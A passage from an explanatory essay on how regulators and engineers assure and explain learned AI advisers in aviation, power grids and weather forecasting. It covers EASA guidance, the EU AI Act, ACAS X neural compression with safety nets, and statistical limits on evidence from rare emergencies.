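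Issue 02 of the concept paper does not cover reinforcement learning, which many experimental advisers for air traffic and power grids use. The draft Issue 03 adds it, and EASA took comments on that draft until 12 August 2026. Suppliers of these advisers therefore have draft guidance but no final rule on what the advisers' explanations must achieve.

Engineers also lack a finished technical standard for learned models. For conventional aircraft software, they follow DO-178C, which requires them to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and that code back to the requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes how this tracing fails for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training and weights that no requirements document specifies. It attributes part of the failure to unpredictable outputs, but a network with fixed weights normally gives the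 same output for the same input. The harder problem is that no written requirement determines what that output should be.

A dedicated standard, ED-324, had a target date of December 2026. Speakers at a EUROCONTROL event in mid-November still discussed it as an emerging standard (Corry, 2026, *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol*).

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. It favours an incremental approach, starting with lower-risk uses to gain experience. The roadmap is a plan and contains no test of fidelity or intelligibility. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the two agencies agreed that their leaders would regularly review certification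 pathways and flight deck automation together.

### Electricity and nuclear power

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It leaves most aviation systems to aviation's own rules, so EASA wrote its proposal in response to the act. The act applies directly to electricity, where an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of the supply. A tool that protects lines from dangerous overloads could qualify, but one that only reduces the cost of congestion probably would not.

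Suppliers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the company using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, describe its ability to explain its output. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Suppliers would show compliance mainly through technical documentation, test results, logs and instructions for use.

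These duties require systems to be understandable and perform well, but they include no separate test of whether an explanation matches the model. The act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but this right does not cover critical infrastructure.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in June the EU Council gave final approval to amendments that delay them. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure such as electricity grids, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

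The mandatory standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) focus more on what operators must achieve than on explanations. For example, transmission operators must ensure that someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. They are responsible for the result whether they use a learned model or conventional software.

The nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published joint considerations for AI in 2024. They advise developers to consider how much autonomy a system has and how serious its failure would be. Their advice covers principles and includes no measure of an explanation's fidelity that a plant operator could use to show compliance.

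### What the Texas grid operator wants

A company that runs a grid has its own reasons to want explanations. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid with more than 27 million customers. Tirupati and Fu (2025) write in a presentation on ERCOT's AI work, *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*, that its applications must be reliable, reproducible, interpretable, trustworthy and traceable.

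The reasons they give include keeping the power on, regulatory compliance, legal disputes, financial implications and data retention. ERCOT may have to justify a decision months after the operator made it, so it is important that explanations, as well as decisions, can be reproduced. LIME draws its variants at random, and a language model may give a different reason each time someone asks. A company would therefore have to save the explanation along with the inputs, the model version and the settings of the explanation method.

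Tirupati and Fu also cite four principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The system should give explanations, the explanations should be meaningful to their audience, they should correctly reflect how the system made its decision, and the system should recognise when it lacks the confidence or data to give a reliable answer. These principles require both intelligibility and fidelity, and they require fidelity more explicitly than EASA's guidance does. But their presentation sets no threshold for either and describes no test.

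When Tirupati and Fu gave the presentation, ERCOT was using AI to detect cyber threats and to forecast battery charge and the demand of *large flexible loads*, big consumers that can reduce their use when asked. None of these systems recommended switching actions. For the flexible loads, Tirupati and Fu suggest that explanations could show the influence of weather, time of day, price and stress on the grid. On a hot afternoon all four may change together, so how much influence the explanation method assigns to each would depend heavily on how it treats related inputs. ERCOT can still test the forecast without any explanation by comparing it with actual demand a day later.

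### Collision avoidance without reasons

Airliners carry a system that gives pilots instructions without reasons. If two aircraft come dangerously close, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots have only seconds to respond, and international rules require them to follow the system even when a controller says the opposite. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, one crew followed the controller instead. Both aircraft descended and collided, and 71 people died.

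TCAS II uses rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, uses logic that a computer calculated. Engineers specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome is, with a very large penalty for a near-collision and small ones for unnecessary alerts. An optimisation program then works out a score for every advisory in every situation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

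Here s is the situation, a is the advisory, r is the immediate reward (negative for a penalty), and P is the probability that the situation becomes s′ a moment later. The formula adds the immediate reward to the best total the system can expect afterwards. The results fill a large table. In flight, the system looks up the situation and issues the advisory with the highest score.

The complete and accurate explanation for any advisory is that it had the highest score, but a pilot couldn't use that to predict the next one. Standards bodies still published performance standards for the airliner version in 2018 and for a drone version in 2020. Engineers could test the logic in huge numbers of simulated encounters and count the near-collisions and unnecessary alerts. They could also examine the penalties and assumptions behind the table, because people had written them down.

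The table can be too large for a current flight management computer, so researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw output of the optimisation at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced table for horizontal manoeuvres exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory.

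### Checking the neural copy

A network that copies the table almost perfectly might still output an instruction for the pilot to turn towards the other aircraft in a few situations. Researchers first tried to rule this out with *formal verification*, which proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a region. The tool Reluplex proved properties of early collision avoidance networks, but its computing time can grow exponentially with network size. Other tools handle larger networks by calculating a range that contains every possible output. According to Christensen and colleagues, an earlier comparison found no tool that was both complete and able to handle large problems.

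A proof also covers only the stated property. Engineers might prove that the network never advises a left turn when an intruder is close on the left, but still not know whether it makes errors in other kinds of encounters. EASA considers formal methods promising but notes that current ones seem limited to local evaluations.

Christensen and colleagues took a simpler approach, called a *safety net*. They ran the networks on every entry in the table and saved each entry where a network gave the wrong advisory. In flight, the system uses the table's advisory if the situation matches a saved entry, and the network's advisory otherwise. They tested the method on two open-source prototypes, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres.

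| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Situations checked | about 2.2 million | about 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and exceptions together | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| Time per decision on a workstation processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The combined system agrees with the table in every situation checked. A worse network would only make the list of exceptions longer. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's objectives for testing and generalisation, because nobody has to estimate an error rate from a sample. Their argument doesn't depend on explaining how the networks work.

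The guarantee covers only the points in the table. Real aircraft fly between those points, so the system moves each situation to the nearest one. If the table had entries for ranges of 10,000 and 12,000 feet, the system would use the 10,000-foot advisory for an intruder 10,900 feet away. The original system instead blends the scores of neighbouring points. Earlier work on a safety net proved agreement across whole regions between points, but only for a much reduced problem.

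The horizontal prototype also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Covering the full range of speeds and distances would take roughly 1.2 billion situations for each part of the horizontal system, compared with 53,792 in the prototype. If the table's assumptions about how intruders manoeuvre are wrong, the safety net will reproduce the resulting mistakes.

Most control room advisers have no such table to copy, and they have too many inputs for anyone to test every combination. The voltage controller that researchers explained with SHAP and a language model reads 33 voltages. With only ten possible values for each, there would be 10³³ combinations, and a computer checking a billion per second would take more than two million times the age of the universe.

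### Hurricane forecasts

Forecasters have accepted learned weather models quickly, even though nobody can check them on every possible state of the atmosphere. The US National Hurricane Center has used them since June 2025, and Google DeepMind's model soon became one of its best tools. In the 2025 Atlantic season, that model predicted storm paths more accurately than the leading physics-based models.

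The score for a path forecast is simply the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions. With a forecast every six hours, a storm that lasts ten days gives about 20 chances to check a five-day forecast. These checks are not independent, because successive forecasts start from similar weather, but the next storm soon adds more. Forecasts also don't affect the storm's path, so forecasters can score every model against the same outcome, including models whose forecasts nobody acted on.

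Forecasters can compare the learned model with older physics-based models, and a person still issues the official forecast, so the center can use the learned model without depending on it alone. But the evidence has gaps. An average Atlantic season has only about 14 named storms, so one year's results may partly reflect the kind of storms that formed. A low average error can also hide one very bad forecast, and one badly predicted storm near a city could matter more than dozens of accurate forecasts over the open ocean.

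### Why emergencies leave a thin record

A control room adviser gets much less feedback on the decisions that matter most. A standard calculation shows how much less. If a model has handled n independent cases without a failure, its true failure rate p could still be as high as the value that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

at 95% confidence, which is approximately 3/n. Suppose a grid adviser gives 100 routine recommendations a day for a year and none is unsafe. That makes 36,500 cases, so its failure rate on routine recommendations is probably below 1 in 12,000.

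Suppose the same grid has four emergencies a year in which several lines fail together. After ten years without a mistake, the adviser would have handled 40 of them, and its failure rate in such emergencies could still be as high as about 7%. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1% would take 75 years without a mistake. Routine recommendations can't supply the missing evidence, because the model may behave quite differently when several lines are out.

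Aviation sets a far stricter standard for its most critical systems. A failure that could cause a catastrophe should happen less often than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this from experience alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, so manufacturers have always needed other evidence, such as analysis of the design.

Collision avoidance was accepted on the basis of simulated tests, which can produce thousands of emergencies in a day. Two aircraft on a collision course can meet in a limited number of ways, so engineers can generate encounters that cover them well. Grid emergencies are harder to cover because they involve many more components, along with protection equipment, weather and human decisions. Simulated tests cover only the combinations that engineers included, and any mistakes in the simulator carry over into the results.

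A company's record of a model's performance should count unsafe recommendations, including those nobody followed, instead of only incidents. Operators prevent incidents by rejecting bad advice, so counting only incidents credits the model with their judgement. The record also applies only to a particular model in a particular place. EASA wants developers to reassess the operating conditions and data when, for example, an approved conflict-resolution tool moves to another control centre. A grid company would need to do something similar after retraining its advisory model or connecting a large wind farm.

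### Can a good record replace an explanation?

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* that a system doesn't necessarily need to be transparent to controllers as long as it is effective. They drew on the MAHALO and ARTIMATION trials and presented their conclusions to EASA. They say that when time is short, controllers generally prefer any workable solution, and that it is enough to show the separation between aircraft it would produce. They make an exception for disagreements, where they consider an explanation critical to building trust.

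The trials support the claim about what controllers prefer, but they are weaker evidence that controllers are safe without explanations, because the researchers did not deliberately include unsafe advice.

EASA applies similar reasoning to the AI tools that aviation organisations use. Its paper for Asian and Pacific authorities suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A grid company could make the same case for an adviser if it checked each of the adviser's actions in a power-flow simulation. The case would hold only for what the simulation covers. The simulation would miss an overload that is absent from the forecast, because the simulator and the adviser use the same forecast.

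Other researchers consider good performance insufficient. In *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development*, Neophytides (2026) writes that an aerospace system also needs explainability, tests under changed conditions and a predictable fallback. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares explaining a model to inspecting a structure. A bridge may have carried traffic safely for years and still have a crack that will make it fail under a heavier load. Similarly, the networks that read chest X-rays had good results until they were tested on images from new hospitals, and saliency maps had shown part of the reason.

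Those who favor relying on the record can reply that an inspection is only as reliable as its instrument. Engineers can test a crack detector on metal with known flaws. In comparable tests, explanation methods have missed planted clues or given convincing accounts of the wrong cause. Explanations of a thousand ordinary decisions may also be no more useful than the decisions themselves for predicting what the model will do in an emergency. On this view, a company with a limited budget should spend it on harder simulations, on monitoring whether conditions have moved outside the tested range, and on a simple backup system.

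*Explainable AI* also acknowledges the objection that a perfect model would need no explanation for certification, because it would never fail. But an engineer can only prove a model perfect by checking every condition, which is possible for a few million table entries but impossible for 33 voltages. Monitoring has a similar weakness, because it can easily detect a voltage outside the tested range but may miss an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values. For instance, the two models of the export line had identical records in every possible state of the grid and would differ only when a meter failed.

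The best argument for explanations is that they can direct testing even when they are unreliable. If SHAP suggests that an adviser relies on one flow meter, an engineer can simulate a fault in that meter to see how the adviser responds. The engineer loses an hour if the suggestion was wrong, but otherwise the test reveals a failure that years of normal operation might never have shown. Developers can run such tests before the adviser reaches a control room, and each one adds to the record a condition new to the adviser.
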